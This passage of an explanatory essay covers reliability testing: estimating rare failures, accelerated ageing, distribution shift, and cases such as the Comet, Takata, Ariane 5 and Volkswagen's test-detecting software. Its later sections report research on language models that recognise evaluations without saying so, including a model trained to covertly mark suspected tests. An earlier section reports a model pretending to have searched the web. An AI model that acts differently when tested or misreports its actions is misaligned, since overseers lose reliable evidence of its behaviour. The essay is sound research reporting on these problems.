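where h(x) is 1 if run x failed and 0 otherwise, p(x) is how likely that run would be in normal use, and q(x) is how likely it was in the test. The engineers must know p, and the test must give some chance to every kind of failure that can happen in use. Otherwise the estimate omits it.

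In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues applied this to harmful answers from language models. They altered each model's internal activity so that it refused less often, sampled answers from the altered version, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 samples from the original model with no harmful answers would only have ruled out rates above about one in 167.

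Their results also show how misleading a short test can be. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when asked each one once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them when asked each one 10,000 times. For one request to Phi-4, a harmless-looking paraphrase raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000, so an accurate estimate for one wording does not reliably predict the probability for another. The method needs access to the model's weights and a reliable way to recognise harm. The researchers used another language model as the judge.

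Subset simulation divides a rare failure into steps that are each fairly common. Engineers might find the hottest tenth of the generator's test runs, explore variations on those, keep the hottest tenth again, and continue until some runs melt the wall. If they keep the hottest tenth three times, and 41 per cent of the final runs melt the wall, the probability of melting is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.41, or about four in 10,000.

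In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) got that figure for the language model Qwen3-14B lapsing into endless repetition. They used 3,700 runs, in which ordinary sampling would have produced one or two cases. For four failures common enough to check by direct sampling, their average estimates agreed with the sampled rates. But changing the procedure that generated the prompts shifted some estimates by up to a factor of 100, and the researchers warn against reading any of them as rates in real use.

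Subset simulation also needs a quantity that rises as the system approaches failure, as wall temperature does. Software often has no such quantity because, as Littlewood and Strigini observe, it tends to fail on particular combinations of events rather than under increasing stress.

### Searching for failures and adding backups

A red team can try to make the design fail without estimating probabilities. This is often the most useful approach, because engineers can repair a fault without knowing how rare it is. But it doesn't show how safe the repaired design is. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a search can find failures too rare to matter and miss common ones by looking in the wrong place. Automating the search is also hard. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of training a model to produce realistic examples of a rare behaviour.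 No earlier training method beat a simple baseline that starts by sampling until it finds real examples.

Redundancy reduces the reliability that each part needs. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a control program that vote on every output. Each version is wrong once in a million runs. If their errors are independent, at least two are wrong in the same run about three times in a trillion. At one run a second, the system fails about once in 93 million hours. If the errors are not independent, the chance of failure in a single hour could be as high as one in 100.

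Errors in separately written versions of a program generally aren't independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 such versions on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder to handle correctly, so different programmers are more likely to get the same ones wrong. Versions written by the same AI model probably share even more mistakes.

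Testing cannot easily justify the assumption that versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. Engineers who tested for a century would have a 92 per cent chance of seeing no joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would underestimate the true rate of joint failure by a factor of several hundred.

### Forecasting from near misses and past use

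Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, predicted failures that had not yet happened by measuring how close a model came to failing on the prompts they tested. A prompt that gets a harmful answer once in 200 tries will usually look safe in a single test, but the model is closer to failing on it than on a prompt that would need a billion tries. The researchers measured the probability of a harmful answer for each prompt in a small sample. From the ten highest values, they extrapolated to the worst prompt in a much larger set using extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima such as record floods. The extrapolation is a straight line on a suitable logarithmic scale.

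When the researchers forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 per cent across all combinations of models and sample sizes. The average error was still 1.7 powers of ten, about a factor of 50, so the forecasts outside that range must have been very far off. About a third of forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes less computation than measuring the probability of any harmful answer but covers less. The researchers also drew both sets of prompts from the same source, so the results do not show how well the method would work if users changed their behaviour.

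Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested forecasts of how often OpenAI's models would misbehave in real use. They had a new model write the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations, counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and counted them again after release. Across 60 comparisons, the forecasts were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real rates, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

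Much of that accuracy came from how little the rates changed between models. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming each rate would match the previous model's, though they did better for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments rather than to changes in what users asked.

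The zero-failure bound also applies to simulated conversations. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues give this case as a limitation of their method. They propose oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling, as in importance sampling. That would still miss failures that arise only from a new model's new abilities, because people using the old model had no reason to request tasks that need those abilities.

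## Testing for damage that builds up over years

The zero-failure bound assumes a constant failure rate, but many machines become more likely to fail as they age because walls crack, seals harden and bearings lose metal. A month without failures reveals little about these later failures, even if the developer runs a thousand generators at once.

### Why a clean first year proves so little

Engineers often describe ageing with the Weibull distribution, named after the Swedish engineer Waloddi Weibull. The chance that a machine survives to age t is

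R(t) = exp(−(t/η)^β).

The scale, η, is the age by which 63 per cent of the machines have failed. The shape, β, determines how the failure rate changes with age. As IEEE's *Weibull distribution* explains, a shape below 1 gives a falling failure rate, typical of manufacturing faults that show up early. A shape of 1 gives a constant rate, and a shape above 1 gives a rate that rises as the machines wear out. With a shape of 3, the failure rate grows with the square of age, so it is 400 times as high at twenty years as at one.

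If the developer runs 200 generators for a year each and none fails, the engineers can rule out a first-year failure chance above 1.5 per cent. For each later age, the table shows the highest chance of failure by that age that is still consistent with these results.

| Weibull shape | By year 5 | By year 10 | By year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no ageing) | 7% | 14% | 26% |
| 2 | 31% | 78% | almost 100% |
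| 3 | 85% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Engineers can't tell from the clean record which row applies, so they have to get the shape from older products that wore out in the same way, or from knowledge of the materials.

Lengthening a test helps more than adding machines to it. With a shape of 3, doubling the length of a test gives as much evidence as running eight times as many machines. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of generators fail within 20 years, engineers could run 300 of them for 20 years or 2.4 million of them for one year. Neither test is practical, so engineers look for ways to make the damage happen faster.

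### Making the damage happen faster

In accelerated life testing, engineers run a product in harsher conditions than it will meet in use, then apply a formula to convert test time into time in use. For heat they usually use the Arrhenius relation, which chemists developed to describe how reactions speed up with temperature. Each hour in the test stands for this many hours in use:

exp[(E/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)].

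The temperatures are in kelvin, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. E is the activation energy, roughly the energy that atoms or molecules need to undergo the damaging reaction. Heat speeds up the damage more when E is higher.

Suppose the generator's control electronics run at 55°C, and a batch survives 1,000 hours in an oven at 125°C. If the damage has an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, each oven hour represents about 78 hours of use, so the test represents about 78,000 hours, or nine years. If the mechanism that matters in use has an activation energy of 0.3 electronvolts, each oven hour represents only 6.5 hours of use, and the test represents about nine months. The oven result is the same in both cases. As ReliaWiki's *Arrhenius Relationship* points out, the ratio of use hours to oven hours for two given temperatures depends only on the activation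 energy engineers assume.

Engineers can measure the activation energy by running ovens at several temperatures and comparing how long the parts last, but this gives them the value only for whatever fails first in an oven. Suppose the electronics have two weaknesses. One has an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts and destroys the part after 2,000 hours at 125°C. The other has an activation energy of 0.3 electronvolts and would take 10,000 hours at that temperature, so nobody sees it before the first destroys the part. At 55°C, the first weakness would take nearly 18 years to destroy the part and the second about seven, so customers would see failures from the weakness that the oven test missed.

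Other formulas have the same difficulty. When a machine heats up and cools down, its materials expand and shrink by different amounts, which strains the joints between them. The Coffin-Manson relation gives the number of cycles a joint survives as

N = A × (ΔT)^−m,

where ΔT is the temperature swing and A and m depend on the material. If the test swings through 100 degrees and real use through 25, each test cycle stands for 4^m cycles of use. That is 16 if m is 2, a common value for solder, and 256 if m is 4, which is more typical of harder metals.

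Peck's model adds humidity to the Arrhenius relation:

life = A × (relative humidity)^−n × exp(E/kT).

For electronics, engineers often set n to about 3 and E to about 0.8 electronvolts. With those values, 1,000 hours at 85°C and 85 per cent humidity are equivalent to about 36 years at 30°C and 60 per cent humidity. Escobar and Meeker (2007) review many models of this kind, including ones for voltage and light.

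Most machines suffer several kinds of load, and Miner's rule adds up the damage. If a part would survive N₁ cycles of one load and N₂ of another, and it has had n₁ and n₂ of them, the rule predicts failure when

n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ = 1.

Miner's rule estimates wear by adding up the fraction of a part's life that each type of load uses. If a generator wall can survive 10,000 full starts or 100,000 dips in power, the rule estimates that 4,000 starts and 30,000 dips use up 70 per cent of its life. The rule assumes that the order of the loads doesn't matter and that every load does damage, but neither assumption held for the Comet airliner.

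### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet entered service in May 1952 as the first passenger jet. Cabin pressure stretched its thin metal skin once per flight. Repeated stretching can crack metal under loads far too small to break it the first time, a process called fatigue. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), de Havilland believed that each cabin would last about 10,000 flights. One Comet broke up near Elba in January 1954 after 1,290 pressurised flights, killing 35 people. Another crashed near Naples three months later after 900 flights, killing 21.

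In 1953 de Havilland's engineers tested the Comet's cabin for fatigue by repeatedly pressurising its front section, which survived about 18,000 cycles before the skin failed at the corner of a window. After the Elba crash, a committee looking for the cause thought fatigue was much more likely in the wings than in the cabin, and de Havilland's designers still believed the test result removed any doubt about the cabin. Comets returned to service on 23 March 1954, 16 days before the Naples crash.

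The engineers had already used that front section for strength tests, raising the pressure above its working level about 30 times, at most to double. At double pressure, the metal at the window corners, where the stress was highest, stretched permanently. This reduced the stress there in later cycles at normal pressure, so the corners lasted longer. No Comet in service had undergone such a test, so de Havilland had measured the fatigue life of a cabin unlike the ones it was selling. Under Miner's rule, the overpressures would have counted as damage and shortened the predicted life.

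Government engineers at Farnborough then put a whole Comet in a water tank. They repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure in its cabin while flexing its wings, and the cabin failed far sooner than de Havilland's test section had.

| Cabin | What it went through | Pressurisations |
|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's front section | Overpressure, then pressure cycles | 18,000 at failure |
| Fuselage from a later research test | Service, then pressure cycles only | 5,248 at first crack |
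| Farnborough tank aircraft | Service, then pressure cycles and wing loads | 3,060 at failure |
| Elba aircraft | Service | 1,290 at failure |
| Naples aircraft | Service | 900 at failure |

FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* attributes the front section's long life largely to the overpressure. The court of inquiry called the overpressure "a partial explanation", which fits the evidence better. The front section had a stiff bulkhead near the windows, where real cabins had none, and this could have changed the stress around the windows. Fatigue lives also vary by at least nine to one between supposedly identical structures under high stress. That variation could explain the difference between 18,000 cycles and 3,060 even without the overpressure, but it would have to be much wider to explain the difference between 18,000 and 900.

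The later research test suggests another cause. Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris (1962), in *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows*, applied only cabin pressure to a Comet fuselage, without the wing loads. The fuselage first failed after about twice as many cycles as the tank aircraft, and its cracks grew about a quarter as fast. They concluded that the simplifications that make a full-scale test practical are likely to make the product last longer in the test than in service.

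De Havilland's chief structural engineer told the inquiry that he knew the earlier overpressure might have lengthened the section's life. He had thought this didn't matter because 18,000 cycles was far more than any Comet had flown, and the court found his view reasonable given what engineers knew then. From 1956, British rules required a fatigue test on a complete cabin not previously used for strength tests.

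The designers also needed the cabin to be as light as possible so that the aircraft could carry enough passengers far enough to make money. Thicker skin around the windows would have lowered the stress and delayed the cracks, but it would have added weight. The designers could measure weight immediately, while the shorter fatigue life caused by thinner skin became apparent only after hundreds of flights.

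### Takata's airbag inflators

An airbag inflator burns a solid propellant to fill the bag with gas. If the propellant burns too fast, the pressure bursts the metal case and throws fragments into the car. Takata (2016) found that inflators whose propellant had degraded began to rupture after about seven years in a car, and most ruptures came after ten or more.

The propellant contained ammonium nitrate, which absorbs water readily. Over years in a humid climate, moisture seeped past the inflator's seals. At moderate temperatures, most of this water stayed in the booster, a second material that helps ignite the propellant. When the inflator heated past roughly 50 to 65°C, water moved into the main propellant, and it moved back as the inflator cooled. Years of this heating and cooling opened tiny pores in the propellant. Once there were enough pores, flame could spread through them and the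 propellant burned much faster.

A firing test in the early years would have revealed nothing wrong. As the propellant degraded, the peak pressure at first fell slightly, then suddenly rose to dangerous levels in some inflators. The propellant pieces swelled well before they began to burn faster, so their size was an earlier sign of damage.

The standard tests also failed to show how much moisture would get into the inflators. In a typical humidity test, an inflator took in about one fortieth of the water that Takata found in inflators returned from cars. Peck's model can't correct for this because it uses the humidity around the vulnerable material as an input, and here the water first had to get through the seals. Manufacturers also checked the seals with helium, but that test detects leaks driven by pressure, not the slow diffusion that brought in most of the water.

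Takata had an interest in blaming the industry's standard tests, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty in the United States to fraud over false inflator test data. But Orbital ATK's *Takata Inflator Rupture Root Cause Summary Report* (2016), an investigation for a group of carmakers, supports the physical explanation. It found that a rupture required a combination of ammonium nitrate propellant without a drying agent, years of repeated heating in the presence of moisture, and an assembly that let moisture in. Testing heat and humidity separately could therefore miss the problem. Ruptures were uncommon even among old inflators. Takata fired about 245,000 returned inflators, and 660 (0.27 per cent) ruptured. The rate was 0.58 per cent for cars from the most humid group of US states and zero for cars from the least humid.

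Although engineers knew the cause, TK Global (2019), Takata's successor, had still not found an accelerated test that corresponded directly to years in a car. It had put inflators through 4,000 cycles between 0 and 80°C, and through long humid cycles at up to 70°C. These tests showed that newer inflators with a drying agent lasted longer than the old ones, but not how many years they would last. TK Global estimated their lifespan using computer models fitted to field and laboratory data, and it recommended continuing to check inflators from cars on the road.

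TK Global also suspected another source of water. Some inflators contained an ignition material that broke down with age and released moisture inside the case, possibly more than came in from outside. The timing of this breakdown matched the rapid degradation at eight to ten years. Making the air outside an inflator more humid would not speed it up.

### ITER's cooling pipes

Some damage builds up before a machine runs. ITER, a large fusion experiment under construction in southern France, has superconducting magnets that must stay extremely cold, so cooled metal panels called thermal shields separate them from warmer parts of the machine. Nuclear News' *Stress corrosion cracking and welding nonconformities are behind ITER’s fresh delays* (2022) puts the length of cooling pipe on the panels at about 23 kilometres.

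According to ITER's *Machine assembly*, helium tests in November 2021 found leaks in a part that had arrived a year and a half earlier. Bending the pipes and welding them to the panels had left the metal under stress, and small areas near the welds contained chlorine residues. The stress and chlorine together caused stress corrosion cracking, in which a chemical slowly opens cracks in metal under tension. The cracks were up to 2.2 millimetres deep.

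The residues probably came from the silver plating, which was meant to improve the panels. ITER's *Vacuum technology* describes the suspected source as chlorides trapped while the manufacturer plated them. Engineers examined more than 300 panels and found three more leaks, all much smaller. They could not assume that the other pipes were sound, because a leak test detects a crack only once it has gone through the wall. Noh, Rodilla Hoyo and colleagues report in *Recovery of ITER Sector Modules from Critical Issues* that the repair replaced all the pipes. ITER's *Thermal shield repair* explains that contractors also machined the silver off the panel surface beneath the new pipes, which removed the need for the chlorine rinse.

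Counting operating hours would have put the age of these pipes at zero. An accelerated test of the pipe metal would also have missed the cracks if the samples had no welds, bends or traces of chlorine.

### Neutron damage that nobody can yet reproduce

For the fusion generator's inner wall, engineers lack even a test that produces the right kind of damage at a high enough dose. Deuterium-tritium fusion releases neutrons with an energy of about 14 million electronvolts (MeV), several times that of a typical fission neutron. These neutrons knock atoms in the wall out of position. Engineers measure the dose in displacements per atom (dpa). At 20 dpa, each atom has been displaced 20 times on average. Most atoms settle back into the crystal, but the remaining defects gradually harden the metal and make it brittle.

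Fast neutrons also turn some atoms into other elements, producing helium. The helium collects in bubbles, which can make steel swell or crack. For the same number of displaced atoms, 14 MeV neutrons produce more than ten times as much helium in steel as the neutrons in most fission reactors.

ITER's inner wall should receive only about 3 dpa over the machine's life. Designers of DEMO, a planned European demonstration power plant, have aimed for its first set of wall components to withstand about 20 dpa and the next set 50. Commercial plants might need materials that survive 100 dpa or more. No existing source of 14 MeV neutrons comes close to delivering such doses.

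Researchers use two main substitutes, fission reactors and beams of charged particles. Fission reactors have produced dozens of dpa in candidate steels, but with too little helium. Beams can cause the same number of displacements in hours or days, but only in a layer a few thousandths of a millimetre thick. Defects also have less time to move, meet and heal than they would over years in a power plant, so the faster test, like an oven test, can produce a different kind of damage.

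IFMIF-DONES, under construction near Granada in Spain, should come much closer to fusion conditions. Its accelerator will fire deuterium nuclei into a stream of liquid lithium, producing neutrons with energies around 14 MeV. It is designed to deliver 50 dpa in less than three years, in a volume of about a tenth of a litre. Experiments are not due to begin until the 2030s. Japan is planning a similar source called A-FNS, and researchers in the United States have proposed one too.

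Even these machines will not speed up ageing by much. At a modest power density, a power plant wall would take about 10 dpa a year and reach 50 dpa in five years, less than twice the time needed in IFMIF-DONES. The available space will hold small samples but not a complete wall with its coolant, bends and welds. A combination of stress and chemistry cracked ITER's pipes, and tests on small samples could fail to reveal a similar combination in an irradiated wall.

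### Rewarding a model for results that take years

Like rare failures, slow ones usually happen too late to change the AI model that designed the product. A training run lasts weeks or months, while Takata's inflators took at least seven years to rupture. By the time a generator wall cracks in its fifteenth year, the model that designed it will have been replaced many times. For wear-out to affect the reward, the developer has to rely on a faster substitute, such as an oven test or a simulation.

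Training a model on a stand-in for service life can make the stand-in's errors worse. Suppose two controllers would each last nine years at 55°C, one with an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts and the other with 0.3. In the 125°C oven, the first lasts about 1,000 hours and the second about 12,000. A developer who rewards hours in the oven would prefer the second controller, although it lasts no longer in use. If the developer also assumes 0.7 electronvolts for both, the formula predicts a life of more than a century for the second. A model trained on this reward would learn to favour materials with low activation energies, whose lifetimes the formula overestimates most.

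Measuring the damage itself can be a better stand-in for long-term results than measuring performance. Takata's propellant swelled while its peak pressure still looked normal, so a reward based on swelling could have penalized the design earlier. The Comet's cracks would have given less warning. Atkinson and colleagues had stripped the paint and knew where to look, but they found that about 90 per cent of the cabin's life had gone by the time a crack was a quarter of an inch long.

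Either kind of stand-in needs checking against products that have aged in real use. TK Global could compare its models with thousands of inflators from old cars. A fusion wall made of a new alloy has no aged examples to compare with, so a developer could train a model to score well on simulated neutron damage long before anyone could check whether the simulation was right.

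## Comparing the test conditions with the conditions of use

Tests often differ from real use in ways that a formula can't correct, though the calculations so far assume otherwise. The developer might start the fusion generator on purified fuel in a heated hall, while some buyers run it on cheaper fuel in an unheated shed. A difference between the mix of conditions in a test and the mix in use, which statisticians call a *distribution shift*, can reverse the ranking of two designs.

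### The same failure rates in a different mix

Suppose the developer compares two generators, using pure fuel for 95 per cent of the test starts. Buyers use it for only 60 per cent of their starts. The table gives failures per 1,000 starts.

| Design | On pure fuel | On impure fuel | In the test's mix | In the buyers' mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 1 | 20 | 1.95 | 8.6 |
| Generator B | 4 | 6 | 4.1 | 4.8 |

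Each figure in the last two columns is the sum of the failure rates on the two fuels, each multiplied by that fuel's share of starts. For generator A in the buyers' mix, this is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 20 = 8.6. Generator A fails less than half as often as B in the test but nearly twice as often in use. It is the better choice only if impure fuel accounts for less than about 18 per cent of starts.

If the engineers recorded the results for each fuel separately, they can reweight those results to match the buyers' mix without running the machine again. But their estimates of the failure rate for some fuels may be imprecise. If only ten of 200 test starts used impure fuel and none failed, the true failure rate on impure fuel could still be as high as 26 per cent.

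Reweighting cannot help with a condition missing from the test, because there is no failure rate to reweight. Suppose a tenth of all starts happen in freezing weather, and the developer never tested the generator in it. Generator B's overall failure rate could be anywhere from 4.3 per 1,000 starts, if cold starts never fail, to 104 per 1,000, if they always do. More test starts in the heated hall would not narrow that range.

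### Building an operational profile

To find out how buyers use a product, engineers build an *operational profile*, which lists what people do with it and how often. John Musa, who helped develop the method at Bell Labs, describes it in StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, with a telephone service that forwards calls as his example. The engineers list the operations, such as forwarding a fax or entering a new number. They estimate how often each occurs from an earlier version, field records or the sales forecasts that justified the project, and divide the tests in the same proportions. Faxes made up 17 per cent of the service's use, so the engineers allotted them 85 of the 500 test cases. During testing, a program runs the operations in random order at these frequencies.

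Allocating tests strictly by frequency of use would leave rare but critical operations, such as emergency shutdowns, almost untested, so Musa gives them extra tests. He puts the running cost of the whole method at 0.1 to 3 per cent of a project's budget, and reports that customers found a tenth as many problems in an AT&T switching system after engineers adopted the method. But Musa was promoting the method, and the two releases he compared may have differed in other ways.

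A list of operations also leaves out the order in which they happen. A generator might restart reliably from cold but fail when someone restarts it straight after a shutdown. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) describes usage models that account for order by giving the probability of moving from each state of the system to each other state. Engineers also have to specify the surroundings, since "start the generator" is the same operation in a heated hall and a freezing shed.

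### A circuit that depended on its place on the chip

Changed conditions are especially harmful if the search for a high score has made the design depend on incidental features of the test. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Adrian Thompson (1996) used an evolutionary search to design a circuit on a chip with rewirable logic cells. The circuit could use 100 cells and had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one without a clock. A computer loaded 50 candidate circuits onto the chip in turn, played each one ten half-second tones, and scored it by the difference between its average output voltages for the two frequencies. It then produced the next 50 by combining and randomly altering the candidates, favouring those with higher scores. After about 4,100 rounds, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

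Thompson then held the output of individual cells constant to see which ones mattered. The circuit needed only 32 cells. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet holding them constant made the circuit work worse. He suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, which a human designer would normally try to avoid.

The chip stayed within about 5°C of 31°C during the search, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. At 23.5°C and at 43°C, the circuit's output was wrong for a small fraction of the time. When Thompson moved the best circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. These failures were mild, but the changes in conditions were also small. Similarly, a rocket designed in a simulation with only one wind can end up tuned to that wind.

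Some of the sensitivity to temperature was inherent in the task, because the circuit could measure time only by the speed of its components, which varies with temperature. The sensitivity to position was easier to avoid. Another circuit in the final population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score in the new position, but the original test did not favour circuits that would still work after being moved.

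### Equal scores and different behaviour

Machine learning has the same problem. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on a held-out test, one whose results nobody used to choose or improve the model. They trained models repeatedly, changing only arbitrary details such as the random numbers used at the start. The models scored about the same on held-out data from the same source as the training data, but performed differently in *stress tests*, which changed the inputs in ways that matter in practice. They found this in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

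Underspecification is a form of neglect, since chance decides which of the models with equally good test scores a developer gets. D'Amour and colleagues contrast it with cases in which a model can score highly only by relying on something it shouldn't. For example, one model for diagnosing skin cancer relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. This was a trade-off, because the marks carried real information in the test images and a model that ignored them would have scored lower.

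A developer can distinguish the two by training several copies and stress-testing them all. If the copies fail in different ways, the developer can keep one that does well on the stress test without scoring lower on the original test, but will need a new stress test to confirm the choice. If they all fail in the same way, the developer probably has to change the training data or the score.

### Ariane 5

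In other cases the design stays the same but the conditions change. The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the fault was in a guidance unit that engineers had taken almost unchanged from Ariane 4. Its software converted a value related to horizontal speed into a format that cannot hold numbers above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value exceeded that limit.

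The unit's computer shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit ran identical software and had failed a moment earlier for the same reason. The rocket's main computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to an extreme position.

The calculation that failed had no use after lift-off. On Ariane 4, engineers had let it keep running into the flight so that they could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but engineers kept it, presumably because they were reluctant to change software that worked.

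Engineers had identified seven values that could cause this kind of error. They protected only four, partly to limit the load on the computer, and reasoned that the other three either were physically limited or had a large margin. That was true of horizontal speed on Ariane 4, but the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody checked the reasoning against it. In simulations of the whole flight, engineers replaced the real unit with a software model, partly because they considered the unit already qualified. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

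### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently in tests because engineers designed them to. US regulators measured exhaust by running a car on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, software in the cars recognised this sequence and turned the emission controls fully on, but turned them down on the road. Regulators quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* said the clues the software used included steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure.

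Researchers at West Virginia University showed the difference by driving three diesel cars with portable instruments on board. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) gives the legal limit for nitrogen oxides as 0.043 grams per kilometre. The report does not name the makes, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two cars with high emissions as Volkswagens.

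| Car | Laboratory | Road, by route | Road divided by laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A | 0.022 | 0.614 to 1.505 | 28 to 68 |
| Vehicle B | 0.016 | 0.344 to 0.815 | 22 to 51 |

The comparison favours the cars because the road trips began with warm engines, while the laboratory test included a cold start, which raises emissions. However, a high reading on the road doesn't prove that anyone cheated. The third car stayed near the limit on most routes but emitted about ten times as much on a mountain road. For the worse of the two cars with similar exhaust systems, Thompson and colleagues suggested innocent explanations, such as a catalyst that was too small. Regulators then questioned Volkswagen for more than 18 months while its employees concealed the software.

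The company knew about this trade-off. Its engineers had concluded that they could not build a diesel engine that both met the limit and attracted enough buyers. When some cars later developed hardware faults, engineers suspected that running in test mode was straining the exhaust system. They updated the software so that the cars would spend less time in that mode.

Reweighting the laboratory results could not have revealed the true emissions. Even a laboratory test that included every speed and temperature found on the road would have given the wrong result if the software could still detect the test.

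### Language models that recognise tests

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect a test, but a language model can learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models it examined, a simple classifier reading the model's internal activity would, given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, pick out the test prompt more than 70 per cent of the time. The classifier may have been detecting differences in style, so this result doesn't show that the models recognised the tests as tests or acted on that recognition.

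Developers usually check whether a model recognises a test by searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence that this method is becoming less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute compared two older Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent, but the share of tests in which the model mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent.

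To check whether other methods could detect when a model recognises a test without saying so, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tried three families of methods that read a model's internal activity, without building in any information about what the sign meant. None could reliably predict when the sign would appear. The model added it to 99.7 per cent of its answers on one set of exam questions but to only 5 per cent on a standard set of harmful requests, so the results are more informative about tests that look like exams than about safety tests.

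Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In some of the experiments that Donnelly and colleagues review, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. In others, it had little effect on their answers. The size and even the direction of the effect varied between models. When a model recognises a test, a developer therefore can't assume either that it is hiding bad behaviour or that its test results are a fair sample of its behaviour in use.

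### What a tester can do

Testers can vary the conditions at random. After his experiment, Adrian Thompson proposed scoring each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supplied with different voltages. A circuit that relied on the quirks of one chip would then score poorly. The chips could run in parallel, so the main cost would be equipment, but he warned that success was not certain because the tests could not include every combination. If each trial is expensive, varying the conditions also leaves few trials for each set of conditions. Dividing 200 starts among ten sets leaves 20 for each, and 20 starts without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of 14 per cent.

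Random conditions also make a test harder to recognise. The West Virginia road tests had a budget of about $69,000, according to a 2016 presentation by Carder, Besch and colleagues, a small fraction of the $4.3 billion in penalties that followed. The US settlement required Volkswagen to test its cars on the road with portable instruments. For language models, the closest equivalent is to replay real conversations, as OpenAI's researchers did to forecast misbehaviour. However, results are harder to compare when conditions vary. One of the Volkswagens emitted 0.41 grams per kilometre on one motorway trip and 0.81 on another over the same route, when it met rush-hour traffic and its exhaust filter was cleaning itself.

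Testers can also go beyond the conditions they expect, such as by running the generator on dirtier fuel than any buyer should use. This gives some protection against a poor operational profile, and accelerated ageing uses the same idea to save time. However, testing under exaggerated conditions can damage the test machine, or lead the developer to reject a design over a failure that would never happen in use. It also helps only with conditions someone thinks to exaggerate. For example, engineers tested Ariane 5's guidance unit beyond the environmental conditions they expected in flight, but never on the rocket's trajectory.

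The option that needs the least testing is to state the range of conditions in which the result holds. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board wanted every mission-critical device to come with a "declaration of limitation", and thought that one for the guidance unit would have exposed the conflict with the new trajectory. Engineers still have to work out the limits that their design choices impose, and whoever reuses the device has to compare those limits with the new conditions. A declaration can't include a limit that nobody has noticed, such as a circuit's dependence on its position on a chip. It is also reliable only if the design behaves the same way in use as in a test under the same conditions, and Volkswagen's cars did not.

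## What selection by test score does to qualities nobody scores

Volkswagen's engineers knew they were giving up clean exhaust to sell cars. When a scored quality and an unscored one compete for the same money, material or space, selecting designs by test score can sacrifice the unscored one without anyone deciding to. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models this trade-off mathematically and shows when the loss has no limit.

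### How the model works

The model has a developer, who wants good designs, and a search process that looks for them, such as an AI system in training. A design is a list of attributes, each of which the developer wants more of. Three rules apply:

- The true value of a design, U, rises with every attribute.
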